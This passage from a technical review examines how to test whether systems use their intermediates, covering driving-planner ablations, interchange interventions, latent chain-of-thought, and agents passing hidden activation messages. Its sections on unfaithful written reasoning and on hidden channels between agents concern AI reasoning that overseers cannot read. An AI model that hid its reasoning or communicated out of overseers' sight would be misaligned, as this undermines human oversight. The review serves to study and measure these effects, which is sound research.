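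In PARA-Drive, which Weng and colleagues went on to build, the planner takes only the BEV grid and information about the car itself. Modules for mapping, motion prediction and occupancy prediction branch off the same grid, and everything trains together. Training a design of this kind without the occupancy module raised the collision rate from 0.20% to 0.64% and the rate of driving off the road from 0.32% to 4.19%. Leaving out motion prediction had about the same effect. Leaving out mapping did not increase collisions, but the car strayed from its lane more than twice as often. The modules help because training them improves the grid that the planner depends on.

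Switching the same modules off in the finished system doesn't change the path, because the planner doesn't receive their outputs. Weng and colleagues present this as an advantage, since the system runs 2.77 times as fast as UniAD with the modules off, and an operator can turn them on for safety checks or for the display. The display shows what the shared grid contains but not what the planner used from it, though Weng and colleagues write that the design does not compromise interpretability.

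A retrained system can also learn to get the same information elsewhere. When the planner received the motion queries directly, the system trained without the occupancy module had a collision rate of 0.14%, close to the original 0.13%. This shows that a system can perform well without occupancy prediction, but not whether a system that has the module uses its output.

### Planning from speed alone

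In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained Ego-MLP, a small network with no view of the road. Its only inputs were a driving command and the car's *ego status* (its velocity, acceleration and heading). They compared it with UniAD and VAD on nuScenes, a set of real driving recordings. The test was *open-loop*, meaning that it compared the planned path with the recording and never let the system drive. They also counted how often the planned path hit a curb, which earlier work had ignored.

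| System | Path error (m) | Collisions (%) | Curb collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD with ego status | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| VAD with ego status | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| Ego-MLP | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| UniAD without ego status | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.93 |
| VAD without ego status | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |

Ego-MLP was about as good as the full systems on path error and collisions. Without ego status, both full systems had larger path errors than a rule that continued straight. The car is driving straight in 73.9% of the nuScenes data, so its current motion predicts the next three seconds very well.

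This comparison shows that a system can score well without perception, but not whether VAD's planning depends on its own perception. To test that, Li, Yu and colleagues gave the trained VAD blank images. Its detection and map scores both fell from over 45 to 0, while its path error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 m. They describe planning as largely unaffected, which is fair for the path error, but collisions rose from 0.33% to 0.54% and curb collisions from 2.47% to 3.71%, increases of about 60% and 50%. Simulated rain cut the map score from 47 to 13, but the collision rate dropped slightly.

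Changing the speed had a far larger effect. The path error rose to 3.19 m when the speed was halved, 6.16 m when it was set to zero, and 208 m when it was set to 100 m/s. The researchers conclude that ego status dominates the plan, and the result with blank images supports this. But a speed of zero means that the car is standing still, so VAD planned to stay where it was. A version of VAD trained without ego status had a path error of 1.25 m. Judged by the increase in path error, setting the speed to zero therefore made speed alone look more than six times as important as speed, acceleration and heading together did when left out of training.

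### How the score can reverse the result

UniAD did clearly better than Ego-MLP on curb collisions, although its path error was higher. The results of other comparisons by Li, Yu and colleagues also depend on the metric. Adding a mapping module to their own simple planner raised path error from 0.55 to 0.96 m and ordinary collisions from 0.59% to 0.89%, but cut curb collisions from 4.26% to 2.60%. When the car was turning, the module cut ordinary collisions from 2.25% to 0.78%. This improvement doesn't show in the average because turns make up only 13% of the test scenes.

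UniAD's final optimisation step is another example. It pushes the path away from other road users without checking where the road ends, so it lowered collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised curb collisions from 1.72% to 7.83%. Weng and colleagues also removed this step, but in their test removing it lowered collisions from 0.40% to 0.16%. They had retrained UniAD after fixing a bug and counted collisions differently, so it is hard to say which result is right. Both teams found that the step made the path less like the human driver's.

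Collision counts in early work were unreliable. Weng and colleagues scored the recorded human driving with UniAD's method and got a collision rate of 0.38%, although none of these collisions had happened. The method used half-metre grid cells and did not rotate the car's outline when it turned. With finer cells and a rotating outline, the rate fell to zero. They then scored AD-MLP, an earlier planner that also works without cameras. It had fewer collisions than UniAD over all scenes (0.20% against 0.40%) but far more in turns and lane changes (0.94% against 0.15%).

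### Masking the modules of a trained system

Yin, Kan and Watzenig (2025) reported more direct evidence in *MAP*. They masked the output of one module at a time in UniV2X, a driving system that combines information from a car and roadside sensors.

| UniV2X | Path error (m) | Collisions (%) | Off-road (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.46 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Tracking masked | 3.43 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
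| Mapping masked | 3.46 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Motion prediction masked | 3.43 | 0.74 | 0.94 |

Yin and colleagues call the loss marginal and suspect that the planner fails to use what the modules provide. Masking never increased the path error, which supports their view. But the collision rate more than doubled without tracking or motion prediction, the modules that should prevent collisions.

The doubling isn't strong evidence either. The collision rates at each time point are multiples of about 0.15%, which suggests roughly 675 test cases. If so, the rise from 0.34% to 0.74% comes from two or three more collisions at each time point. Yin and colleagues also don't say whether they retrained the planner after masking, so this could be either kind of ablation.

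They then built a planner that takes the map features more directly. Removing those features raised its path error from 2.88 to 3.22 m, as they had hoped, but lowered the collision rate from 2.48% to 1.35%. They ran this test on a fifth of the data, where a single collision changes the rate at one time point by almost 0.7 percentage points.

### When the system has to drive

In a *closed-loop* test, the system controls a car in a simulator, and its errors affect what it sees next. A planner that always drives straight soon leaves the road. *Perception in Plan* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists published results for Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes. AD-MLP completed none successfully and had a driving score of 18.05 out of 100. VAD scored 42.35 and UniAD 45.81.

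These results contradict the idea that a planner needs only ego status, though VAD and UniAD still failed on about 85% of the routes. The change of data matters as well as the change of test, since AD-MLP also did badly in the *open-loop* test on Bench2Drive, with a path error of 3.64 m against 0.91 m for VAD. Real recordings may also show the problem if they are varied enough. *TAD-E2E* (2025) introduced a real-world dataset that is 25 times the size of nuScenes and has more complex scenes, and leading systems no longer performed well on it.

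A planner that needs cameras may not need the usual perception modules. UAD, the system in *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024), omits most of them and beat VAD by 41.32 points on long simulated routes. The two systems differ in many other ways, so the comparison isn't a clean ablation, but it does show that a system can drive well without displaying detailed boxes and maps.

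Li, Li and colleagues set their planner's inputs to zero one at a time in a closed-loop driving test. The planner received bird's-eye-view (BEV) features along with separate lists of obstacles, map elements, traffic lights and so on. The simulator supplied these lists, so they were always correct.

| Input set to zero | Driving score |
|---|---|
| None | 95.30 |
| Detailed route | 20.64 |
| Target point | 32.64 |
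| Traffic lights | 49.74 |
| BEV features | 51.66 |
| Current speed | 88.61 |
| Map | 94.55 |
| Obstacles | 94.86 |
| Driving command | 96.61 |

They conclude that the map and the obstacles are insignificant for the final plan. But a car that ignored obstacles would not score 95, and the BEV features also show where the obstacles are. The researchers' measurements suggest that the planner responds to the obstacle list, because small changes to it influenced the planned path more when an obstacle appeared ahead than at other times. The planner probably uses the list, even though the list is redundant with the BEV features. Removing both together would help to settle this, but the researchers report only single removals.

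Changing a traffic light from green to red in the planner's input made the car brake before the stop line. Changing only the route or only the target point had little effect, but changing both made the car follow them, even towards the edge of the road. Someone who had edited only the route might have concluded that the planner didn't use it, although removing the route caused the worst result in the table.

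### When removal makes no difference

If removing an intermediate does no harm, the system may not use it, or it may use it but have the same information from another source. The planner in Zhang and colleagues' system draws on camera features, BEV features and the surrounding vehicles. Removing any one of them lowered its score on one benchmark from 90.2 to between 89.1 and 89.7. Adding up these losses, which total about two points, does not show how much all three contribute together. When two sources overlap, researchers need to remove each one separately and then both together.

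The score may also be unable to detect the loss of a module. A simple check is to remove something that must matter. Replacing the images with blank ones raised VAD's path error on nuScenes by only 0.09 m, and a score that changes so little when the car can't see won't reveal much about the loss of a single module. A module that finds pedestrians should also be tested on scenes with pedestrians in the way, because removing it will hardly change an average over mostly empty roads.

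Finally, the test may be too small to detect an effect. *Lao Siji* (2026), which trained the driver-assistance software openpilot further in simulation, gives a range for each difference and labels those too small to measure as "not resolved". Five rounds of training added 0.142 to openpilot's score, with a range of 0.107 to 0.176, while the last round changed it by −0.006, which was not resolved. Some of the study's ablations also reused driving data produced with the full method, so, as it notes, they measure only what a component adds in the final stage of training. More papers should report ranges and label unresolved differences in their ablations, since the data often show only that there was no measurable effect.

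### When a false intermediate does harm

If a false intermediate makes the output worse, the system responds to that intermediate, but this doesn't show that the true intermediate normally improves the output. Suppose a planner averages its own estimate of the gap ahead with one from a separate module, and both estimates are 40 metres. If the module fails and the planner falls back on its own estimate, the answer is still 40 metres, so the module's estimate had added nothing. But if the module wrongly reports a gap of zero, the average drops to 20 metres and the car brakes unnecessarily.

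To separate the benefit of a true intermediate from the harm of a false one, researchers need to compare the system's output with a true intermediate, with none, and with a false one. The difference between the first two measures the benefit, and the difference between the last two measures the harm. Studies that plant mistakes in a language model's reasoning need the same comparison. On the easy science questions that Lanham and colleagues used, the reasoning text may have added very little, even when a planted mistake changed the answer.

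## Swapping hidden activations when the intermediate cannot be read

Some intermediates are lists of numbers, such as the hidden vectors a latent reasoning model uses to work through a problem, or the vectors some agents send each other instead of text. Nobody can edit such a vector by hand, and ablation shows at most that something in it mattered. To test a claim about what the vector means, researchers swap in activations from a run on a different input.

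### Why reading a value does not show use

Researchers often begin by training a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts some quantity from a network's activations. If a probe can predict a running total from one layer, that layer contains information about the total.

The rest of a network may ignore information that a probe can read from its activations. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical copy of an English language model with one extra neuron, set to −1 if the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. A probe could read the subject's gender perfectly from this neuron, but the neuron has no outgoing connections, so the copy behaves exactly like the original.

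A probe can also compute a value that the network never computed. If a layer holds the numbers 4 and 5 in separate neurons, even a linear probe, which only computes weighted sums, can learn to add them. It will then output 9 whether or not the network ever adds them.

### The swap, step by step

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we think it computes (a + b) + c by first adding a and b and holding the total in a particular group of activations. An interchange intervention tests this as follows:

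1. Run the network on 4 + 5 + 6 and record that group of activations, which should represent 9.
2. Run the network on 1 + 2 + 3, but overwrite the same group with the recorded values.
3. Let the rest of the network run as usual.
4. Compare the output with the prediction, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

Here 1 + 2 + 3 is the *base* input and 4 + 5 + 6 is the *source*. Other outputs are informative too:

| Output | What it suggests about the swapped activations |
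|---|---|
| 12 | They carry what the network needs from a and b |
| 6 | The network does not use them, or has the same information elsewhere |
| 15 | They also carry c, or the finished answer |
| 9 | They carry only one of a and b |

An output of 9 doesn't show whether the swapped activations carry a or b, because 4 + 2 + 3 and 1 + 5 + 3 are both 9. Using 4 + 7 + 6 as the source would distinguish the two cases, since activations carrying only a would then give 9 and those carrying only b would give 11.

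An output of 12 doesn't prove that the network had already added a and b. The activations might hold 4 and 5 separately, with a later layer adding all three numbers at once. The swap shows what information passes through these activations, but not where the addition takes place.

As with any replacement taken from another input, the inserted values are realistic on their own but may not fit the rest of the base run.

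*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of base and source pairs for which the network's output matches the prediction. It needs a baseline, because the swap often shouldn't change the answer. If the hypothesis predicts a changed answer for half of the pairs, a network that answers correctly but is unaffected by the swaps will still score 50%.

### The theory behind the swap

Interchange interventions are based on the theory of causal abstraction, which defines when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a complicated network. The theory requires a mapping from the network's states to the values of the algorithm's variables, such that corresponding interventions on the network and the algorithm have corresponding effects. Several network states can map to the same value, so a network that stores 4 and 5 separately can count as representing their sum, 9.

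Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task about two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. If the first pair is two pentagons and the second is a triangle and a square, the answer is "false", because only the first pair matches. If we replace the result for the second pair with the result from an input where that pair matches, the answer should become "true".

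They built a small network by hand to work this way, with four neurons for each pair. Three shapes give 81 possible inputs, and so 531,441 ways to choose a base and two sources, one for each pair. The network's output matched the algorithm's in every case.

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own neurons. Suppose one neuron holds the sum of two quantities and another holds their difference. Neither neuron holds either quantity alone, but a 45-degree rotation of the two values separates them. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how Llama models add, describes *distributed alignment search*, which looks for such a rotation. The method rotates the activations, swaps a few of the new coordinates, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. Training adjusts only the rotation, to make the output match the algorithm's prediction as often as possible.

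This search makes the method practical for trained networks, but it is risky because researchers train part of the test to give the result they predicted.

### When any network fits any algorithm

A rotation is a very restricted kind of map, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that *any* algorithm for a task then fits *any* network, provided that:

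- the possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are;
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
- in every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that produces it;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. No two inputs share the same activations, so the activations identify the input. After a swap, the map can therefore supply activations that make the network produce the algorithm's predicted output. In the addition example, one entry would turn "1 + 2 + 3 with 9 inserted" into activations for which the network outputs 12. The match would be perfect even if the network had never added the numbers in that order.

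The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the assumption about different inputs almost surely holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The assumption about outputs can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce every word in their vocabularies.

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so the researchers also trained maps of different complexity. On a version of the paired-equality task, rotations gave much lower interchange accuracy in the third layer than in earlier ones. A more complex map, a small reversible neural network, gave nearly perfect accuracy in every layer, but it also scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights. Accuracy for one algorithm, which copied the first input, stayed near 50% with every map, which the researchers attribute to the maps' limited capacity.

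They found the same problem in language models. In one test sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model must supply the name "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses a variable that records the order of the names. Of the Pythia models they tested, only those with 160 and 410 million parameters had learned the task. Yet complex maps fitted the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. The fit was somewhat worse for the fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which couldn't do the task.

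An interchange score can therefore measure the map's ability rather than the network's. A similar problem arose earlier with probes, and researchers never agreed on how powerful a probe should be.

### Do simpler maps solve the problem?

One obvious response is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, the score for linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance, as one would hope. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody has yet found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents nonlinearly, although there are examples in small networks. But Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks encode some information nonlinearly, which a linear map would miss. Their linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network did on the task, which suggests that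 even linear maps can learn part of the task.

They recommend choosing the map case by case, and weighing its accuracy against its complexity when there is no good reason to assume linearity. Testing on unfamiliar inputs also helps. When they trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, the interchange accuracy was low, so the map had not found a general rule about word order. I think every study should also run the same search on an untrained network, since a high score there means that the score comes from the map rather than from anything the network has learned.

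The extra gender neuron illustrates another way linear maps can mislead. In English, the choice between "is" and "are" depends on the subject's number, not its gender. Suppose the model outputs "is" when some activation n is negative and "are" when it is positive. Let the gender neuron be −1 for "The man next to the counter" and +1 for "The woman next to the counter", and let n be −0.5 for both.

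Rotating the two values by 45 degrees gives one coordinate that measures their sum and another that measures their difference. If we replace the sum in the man's sentence with the sum from the woman's (0.5) and keep the man's difference, n minus gender (also 0.5), rotating back gives n = 0.5, and the model outputs "are". The swap makes it look as if the subject's gender controls the verb, although the gender neuron has no effect in an ordinary run.

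*Parasite Features* is named for this kind of false match, which joins a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that controls the output. Sutter and colleagues used linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, and report finding such features in pretrained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks. They conclude that high interchange accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

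We can detect the false match in the example above from the model's ordinary behaviour, because the model writes "are" after "woman" only when someone intervenes. A false hypothesis that also predicts the model's ordinary answers would be much harder to detect.

### Which latent steps can be replaced?

These methods are well suited to latent reasoning models. Two designs, COCONUT and CODI, appear in most studies. COCONUT feeds the model's last hidden state back in as the next input, and its training gradually replaces written steps with these states. CODI trains a model to compress written reasoning into a fixed number of hidden states.

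*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, from February 2026, tested both designs on GPT-2, Llama3-1B and Qwen3-4B. Each model took six latent steps. The researchers set one step to zero, let the model recompute the later ones, and recorded how often the final answer changed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, several models changed 10% to 20% of their answers, or more. On commonsense questions, the figure was mostly below 10%. Middle steps often mattered more than others, and stronger models changed fewer answers.

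Most answers therefore stay the same when any single step is zeroed. The researchers also changed one step and measured how much this shifted the answer probabilities read from each later step. The influence passed mainly from one step to the next in written reasoning, but often skipped steps in latent reasoning. COCONUT in particular often had strong links from early steps directly to the last. Zeroing one step at a time may therefore understate how much the model uses the steps together, as it may when a planner's inputs overlap.

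They also stopped the latent reasoning early and read off an answer. Within the first few steps, a model had solved most of the commonsense questions it would ever solve, while the number of mathematics problems it had solved often kept growing until the sixth step. This count includes every question the model had answered correctly at any step so far, so it can't fall even if a later step makes the answer wrong.

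In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) replaced all the latent states at once and repeated the test throughout training. Each question in their main task, ProsQA, describes a network of one-way links in words and asks which of two candidates can be reached from a starting point. For 405 of the 500 test questions, they were also able to change a link so that the other candidate became the right answer, and they checked each edit with a search algorithm.

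The table shows how often GPT-2 models that had answered the original question correctly switched to the new correct answer. The researchers chose each model at the point in training where it did best on separate validation questions.

| Type of training | Answers that followed the edit (%) |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 72.5 |
| COCONUT | 16.6 |
| CODI | 3.8 |
| Answer only | 0.3 |

COCONUT was the most accurate of the four on the original questions, but it usually gave the same answer after the edit. Near the end of training, it was right on 97% of edits that left the answer unchanged, compared with 21% of edits to the same questions that changed the answer.

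These edits change the *input*, so they don't test the latent states directly. A model that didn't use its latent states and computed the answer from the question alone could still change its answer to match every edit. Jin and colleagues therefore replaced the latent states with zeros, with their averages, or with random noise of the same magnitude. By late in training on ProsQA, none of these replacements changed many answers in either GPT-2 model. They also tried an interchange, swapping the latent states of the original and edited questions, and this rarely changed the answer either.

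The choice of replacement mattered more in a larger model, Llama-1B. With CODI, zeros changed 36.9% of the answers, noise 1.4% and averages 0.4%. The flip rates in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* were measured using zeros, so they may overstate how much some of the steps normally matter.

### When the latent states stop mattering

COCONUT became less responsive to edits during training. The standard schedule replaces one more written step with a latent one every five epochs (passes through the training data). While the second and third steps were becoming latent, GPT-2's accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6%, but the share of answers that followed an edit fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. Two further training runs showed the same drop when the third step became latent. CODI's answers hardly followed the edits at any point.

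Three-step questions showed the largest drop in performance when the third step became latent, since no written reasoning was left for them. When Jin and colleagues delayed that change by six epochs, the drop came six epochs later. This is good evidence that replacing the written steps, rather than training for longer, caused the drop.

The influence of the latent states also fell, but the link between the two declines is less clear. For 68 questions on which the model stopped following the edit, noise in the latent states at first cut the odds of the model's chosen answer by a median factor of about 5.5. By the end of training, this factor was 1.2. But the factor also fell, from 6.9 to 1.1, for 41 questions on which the model kept following the edit. On those questions, the model could respond correctly to a changed question while relying very little on its latent states.

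The decline isn't universal. Jin and colleagues trained separate COCONUT models on two versions of GSM8K, one with two answer options and one that required the model to produce the number itself. With two options, noise changed fewer answers as training went on. Without options, it changed more, and the effect remained high at the end. COCONUT beat written reasoning only on the version with options, where the latent states were losing influence. An accuracy advantage therefore doesn't show that the model relies on its latent reasoning. Each version had only one training run, so the answer format may not fully explain the difference.

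On ProsQA, Jin and colleagues gave the latent states extra guidance by training each one to predict the first word or word fragment of the concept that the written step had reached. This raised the final share of answers that followed an edit from 10% to 30%, and accuracy rose too. The model responded better to edited questions, but its answers did not necessarily depend more on the latent states.

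### Is the answer fixed before written reasoning begins?

Activations can also show what a model has computed before it writes any reasoning. If the answer is already fixed by then, the written reasoning may only justify it.

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, tested this with small arithmetic problems, such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". They trained linear probes to read the values of A and B at every position in the question and the reasoning. For the model Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe before the reasoning began was right about A only 17.9% of the time and about B 50.5%. Once the reasoning was under way, probes could read both values almost perfectly. Eight other models showed a similar pattern, although in one the accuracy for B before the reasoning began reached 67.4%.

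The model therefore didn't seem to have the final answer in advance, though it may sometimes have worked out part of it. A linear probe would miss an answer that wasn't encoded linearly, so Kudo and colleagues also swapped activations. They took activations from a run on a problem whose answer was 7 and inserted them into a run on a problem whose answer was 6, replacing those for one equation across four layers at a time. They counted a swap as successful if the output became 7.

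Swaps in the question had little effect on the final answer, but swaps later in the reasoning often changed it. The swaps that changed the answer were mostly in the equation the model was completing or in the most recent equation that stated a value the model needed. Kudo and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is faithful to the final answer in these problems.

Their measure of success is strict enough that a swap carrying over only a single intermediate value would count as a failure. In their example, the recorded problem has A = 1 + B with B = 6, and the other has A = 2 + B with B = 4. If a swap transferred only the value of B, the correct result would be 2 + 6 = 8, but the test accepts only 7, the recorded problem's answer.

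The test also held the reasoning text fixed. When the model produced its final answer, its context still contained the original "A = 2 + 4", whatever the researchers had inserted earlier. A swap in the question could change the answer directly, but not by making the model write different reasoning. Kudo and colleagues say this indirect route was outside the scope of their study.

In an earlier experiment, Gemma-2 9B, an open model from Google, wrote freely before answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about an athlete was plausible. On three of four tasks, probes could predict the model's answer well from its activations just before the reasoning began. They did worse on the fourth, a logical deduction task. This fits the arithmetic results, since a model can recall which sport an athlete plays but has to work through a deduction.

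The experimenter then pushed the activations towards the opposite answer and looked at how the reasoning changed. Of 69 responses to the sports questions, another model classified 34 as stating true facts and then giving an answer that didn't follow from them. Here the push seems to have affected the answer directly. Another 31 stated false facts that supported the new answer, such as that a bicycle kick is a common way to score in basketball. In those responses, the push could have affected the answer through the text, and an edit test might well have shown that the answer depended on the text.

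This doesn't show that these effects came from an answer formed before the reasoning, because the push continued while the model wrote its reasoning and its answer. The push may also have changed what the model treated as true about sports, although it would be surprising if random errors so often produced claims that matched the new answer.

A cleaner experiment would change the activations only at the end of the question and run the model twice. The first run would keep the original reasoning text, so any change in the answer could not come from different wording. In the second run, the model would write new reasoning. If the answer changed only in the second run, the activations would have affected it through the text.

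## Testing whether agents use each other's messages

A team of language-model agents often answers more questions correctly than a single agent, but the messages they send each other may not be the reason, although developers tend to credit them. The agent that gives the final answer usually also has the original question, so it may solve the problem alone. It may also improve only because the exchange gives it a second attempt.

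Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Accuracy*, measured how much accuracy improves when agents simply answer a second time. Copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered medical exam questions separately and then revised their answers. Accuracy rose from 69.3% to an estimated 70.3% when a copy received no message, and to 70.9% when it received another copy's full reasoning, so more than half of the improvement required no communication.

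### Informative messages and messages that agents act on

Researchers faced this problem before language-model agents existed, when they trained small neural networks to play games and invent their own signals. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguished *positive signaling*, where a message is related to what the sender observes or does even if the receiver doesn't use it, from *positive listening*, where the message changes what the receiver does.

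Their agents exchanged symbols and then chose actions, with payoffs that changed every round. The messages seemed meaningful because they helped predict the sender's next action. In the smallest games, the mutual information between message and action was 0.202. The researchers then trained new agents while replacing every message with a random symbol before it arrived. The senders' original messages still predicted their actions, with mutual information of 0.198, although no other agent had received them.

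The relationship arose because the network used the same layers to produce the action and the message, so the two were correlated even if the message served no purpose. With separate networks, the score fell to 0.028. In the normally trained agents, changing the message had almost no effect on the receiver's action in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest. The messages were also redundant, because both agents could see the payoffs, which predicted the other agent's action about as well as the messages did.

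Correlation can also miss cases where an agent uses the messages it receives. Suppose a sender always announces its action truthfully and the receiver always picks the best reply. The best reply depends on the payoffs, so over many random games the receiver's actions will show no overall correlation with the messages, even though the receiver uses every message. The test therefore has to change the message while keeping the game the same. Lowe and colleagues also warn against setting messages to zero, which can exaggerate their importance, as zeroing can in other ablations.

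### Replacing a hidden message

Some newer systems pass hidden activations between agents instead of text. In LatentMAS, the sender passes on its *key-value cache*, the attention states that a language model stores for each word it has processed. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, adapted the older tests to such messages. They keep the receiver's model, prompt and settings fixed and run it on the same question with:

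1. no message;
2. the message that the sender produced for this question;
3. a message of similar length that the sender produced for another question from the same benchmark;
4. a message that the receiver produced for itself, using the same amount of computation.

Replacing the message with one from another question is an interchange intervention between two agents. A further control takes the message from a different benchmark. Each comparison isolates a different effect:

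| Difference in accuracy | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sender's message minus no message | The overall effect of the channel |
| Another question's message minus no message | The effect of receiving a message about something else |
| Sender's message minus another question's | The value of content about this question |
| Sender's message minus the receiver's own | The value of having a separate agent |
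| Another question's message minus another benchmark's | The value of content about the same kind of task |

Zhang and Emu define the last comparison but report no results for it. For the others, they report differences rather than raw accuracies, so the table below sets accuracy without a message to zero. On GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, a message written for another question lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 6.17 points. Accuracy with the right message was 5.17 points higher, or −1.00 relative to no message. Accuracy with the receiver's own message was another 2.00 points higher, or +1.00 relative to no message.

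| Model and benchmark | Another question's message | Receiver's own message | Sender's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | −6.17 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | +8.33 | +8.33 | +15.00 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | +8.13 | 0.00 | +10.00 |

In the first row, the receiver clearly responded to the message's content, even though the overall effect was only −1.00. The right message was no better than no message, and the 5.17 points measure how much worse the wrong one was, so they don't show that the content helped. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, more than half of the smaller model's gain came from messages about a different problem.

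With the larger model, oddly, a message about the wrong problem helped more than the receiver's own message about the right one. These results come from one run on 40 questions, so a gain of 10 points is a net gain of four questions. Zhang and Emu also recorded how much each replacement changed the probabilities of the receiver's first word, but large changes did not reliably come with higher accuracy.

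### When passing a cache pays

In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) ran a larger audit and controlled whether the receiver needed the message. In one task, the sender receives four invented facts of the form "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel". The receiver gets only a signal word and must choose which of four names goes with it. A program makes up new names and words for every question, so the receiver can't have learned them in training, and guessing is right 25% of the time.

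The tests covered three systems. LatentMAS passes the whole cache, KVComm passes the cache from 11 of the model's 36 layers, and C2C uses a trained network to convert one model's cache for use by another. All three used Qwen3-8B as the receiver. The table shows the percentage of correct answers over three runs of 500 questions.

| Cache given to the receiver | LatentMAS | KVComm | C2C |
|---|---|---|---|
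| From the right question | 100.0 | 31.6 | 23.0 |
| From facts that cannot answer the question | 24.3 | 23.8 | 21.3 |
| From another question | 11.1 | 22.6 | 22.7 |
| All zeros | 1.8 | 24.3 | 6.0 |

With LatentMAS, the receiver got every answer right. When it received another question's cache, it did worse than guessing because it followed the wrong facts, and about 64% of its answers matched the other question's correct label. KVComm carried far less of the information.

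With C2C, the receiver seems to have been guessing even when it had the right cache. Replacing the cache with zeros still lowered its score by 17 points, so a test that used only zeros would have wrongly suggested that the receiver was using the facts. When the researchers put the facts into the receiver's prompt as text, the receiver answered almost every question correctly in all three tests, so the task was not too hard. They caution that they tested one released version of each system and that their result does not invalidate C2C's reported gains on other tasks.

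LatentMAS gave very different results on ordinary benchmarks, which the receiver can solve without help. Qwen3-8B scored 93.68% on GSM8K both with the right cache and with one from another question. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points, but using another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4.

To check that their study wasn't just too small to detect a benefit, Cheng and colleagues tested whether the benefit of the right cache was smaller than 2.8 points, the average gain over text messages that LatentMAS's developers had reported. The benefit was smaller than that in all seven combinations of Qwen3 model and benchmark. The test was inconclusive for Mistral-Nemo-12B, which is from another model family.

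The only clear benefit in these tests was 1.52 points, for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K. Zhang and Emu had found a benefit of 5.17 points for the same system, model and benchmark. The smaller figure is more reliable because it comes from five runs on 500 questions, while theirs comes from three runs on 100.

Passing a cache therefore helps when the sender has information that the receiver lacks and the channel can carry it. It is less certain whether it helps on ordinary benchmarks. The receiver rarely needed the *right* cache, but none of the replacements removed the cache entirely, so the results don't show how the receiver would have performed alone.

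### A task that neither agent can solve alone

Diffusion language models write by filling in masked text over several passes. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that compresses one agent's internal state into four vectors and passes them to another agent while both are still working.

In their clearest test, the first agent knows which of ten slots it needs a code for, and the second agent has the table of codes but doesn't know which slot to look up. The first agent has to request the code, and the second has to send it back so that the first can give the answer. The first agent was right 9.8% of the time without messages, about what guessing among ten codes would give, and 100% of the time with them. When the messages were replaced with ones from another example, it was never right.

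The researchers also changed the code in the second agent's table and left the first agent's input alone. The first agent's answer changed to the new code every time. Like an edit test, this test has a definite right answer after the change, even though nobody can read the message. On another task, with a smaller model, the answer changed in 89.4% of cases but matched the new fact in only 72.9%. Counting only changed answers would have overstated how well the message carried the fact.

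Gazzaev and colleagues' test on natural questions is harder to interpret. Each agent received one of the two facts needed to answer a science question with eight options. Accuracy was 72.6% without messages, 80.8% with the right messages and 46.8% with messages from another question. They call the 34-point difference between right and wrong messages the content effect, but only 8.2 points of it are a gain over having no messages, and the other 25.8 are harm from the wrong ones.

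The receiver may also have relied on the sender's guess at the answer instead of combining two facts. Both agents had the question and the options, and the training encouraged the messages to encode the answer's label, so the sender could have guessed an answer from its own fact and sent that. This would still count as using the message, but not as using the fact the sender was supposed to contribute.

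The timing of messages also mattered. On the science questions, one exchange just before the answer gave 87.8%, better than four exchanges along the way. On the code task, a single late exchange gave only 10.8%, because the second agent couldn't look up the code after receiving the request. A test can therefore underestimate how useful a channel is if it delivers the message at the wrong time.

These results show that researchers can train such a channel to carry chosen information, but not that agents use hidden messages without this training. The add-on also needed training for each task.

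### Agents that exchange text

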